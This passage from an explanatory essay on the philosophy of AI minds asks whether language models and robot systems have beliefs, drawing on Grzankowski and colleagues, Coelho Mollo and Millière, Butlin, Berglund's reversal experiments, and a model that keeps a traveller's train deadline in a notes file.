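The other argument is that a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Neurons explain what people do, but we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs. Similarly, a model that completes "2 + 2 =" is predicting the next token and also doing arithmetic. "It predicts the next word" also fits every answer a model could give, so we can't use it to work out which answer to expect.

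They accept that the sceptics' explanation does compete in one case, when a model says that it feels pain. Its training on people's descriptions of pain is enough to explain why it says so. Sceptics can extend this point to belief, because the training texts are also full of people saying what they believe and want. A model's statements about its own mind are therefore weak evidence, and the case that it has beliefs has to come from its internal states and its other behaviour.

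Grzankowski and colleagues recommend "modest inflationism". On this view, the fact that people readily attribute beliefs to chatbots is evidence that chatbots have them, though we can overrule it. They propose that a model could have beliefs in a lean sense, based on Fodor's account, if it has internal states that can be true or false and that play the causal role of beliefs. They admit that this may be an incomplete account of human belief. It is also undemanding enough that the warehouse robot's record of a crate might qualify as a belief. And people attribute minds very easily. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves mention that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could fool its users.

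### Models with cameras, tools and memories

Many systems now connect a language model to cameras, a robot's body, other programs or a store of notes, which changes how several of the criteria apply. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be about the world. A model trained on pictures and captions might represent only patterns of pixels. And if a language model passes commands to a separate program that moves a robot's arm, the arm doesn't change what the model's states are about.

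An early system of the second general type was Google's PaLM-E, which could find a bag of crisps among other objects on request and direct a robot to pick it up. In their later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robots more interesting, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Engineers train these simultaneously on images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of movements. Some of the resulting states persist because they help the robot to act successfully, so there is a better case that their function concerns the things around the robot.

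Researchers would have to test whether such a robot perceives in Burge's sense, since having a camera is not enough to show that it does. As with bees, they could change the lighting or the distance and see whether the robot's states follow the object or the image. Whether the robot meets Butlin's condition for agency depends on how it was trained. It meets the condition if it learned from the results of its own movements, but if it learned only to copy recorded movements, it resembles the program that copies a trained agent, which Butlin would not count as an agent.

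Tools and memory matter most for whole agency. A text-only model does poorly on some of Aguilera Dreyse's requirements. In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, models that had learned from training texts that A is B often could not answer questions that depended on knowing that B is A. Information that a model can use in only one direction is not available to the whole system in the way Aguilera Dreyse meant. A model that can look up and reread a note can get around this limitation.

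But then it is less clear what the whole system is. Suppose a traveller tells a model that she must reach Kraków before noon, and the model writes this in a file. A week later, a new session of the model reads the file, searches for trains and rejects one that arrives at one o'clock. The model's fixed weights never contained her deadline, and neither session lasted the whole week. If anything wanted her to arrive on time throughout, it was the combination of model, file and search program. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such cases belongs to the model, to one of its parts or to the whole arrangement, and suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways.

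Aguilera Dreyse's requirements favour the whole arrangement, because the deadline is available for whatever the system does next only in the whole arrangement. A sceptic can answer that a travel agency also keeps files, and that an employee who reads one a week later can act on it without the agency having a mind. But the agency's employees have minds, so we can explain what the agency does by what they believe and want. We would need to know whether the model that read the file has beliefs before we could explain the rejection of the train in the same way.
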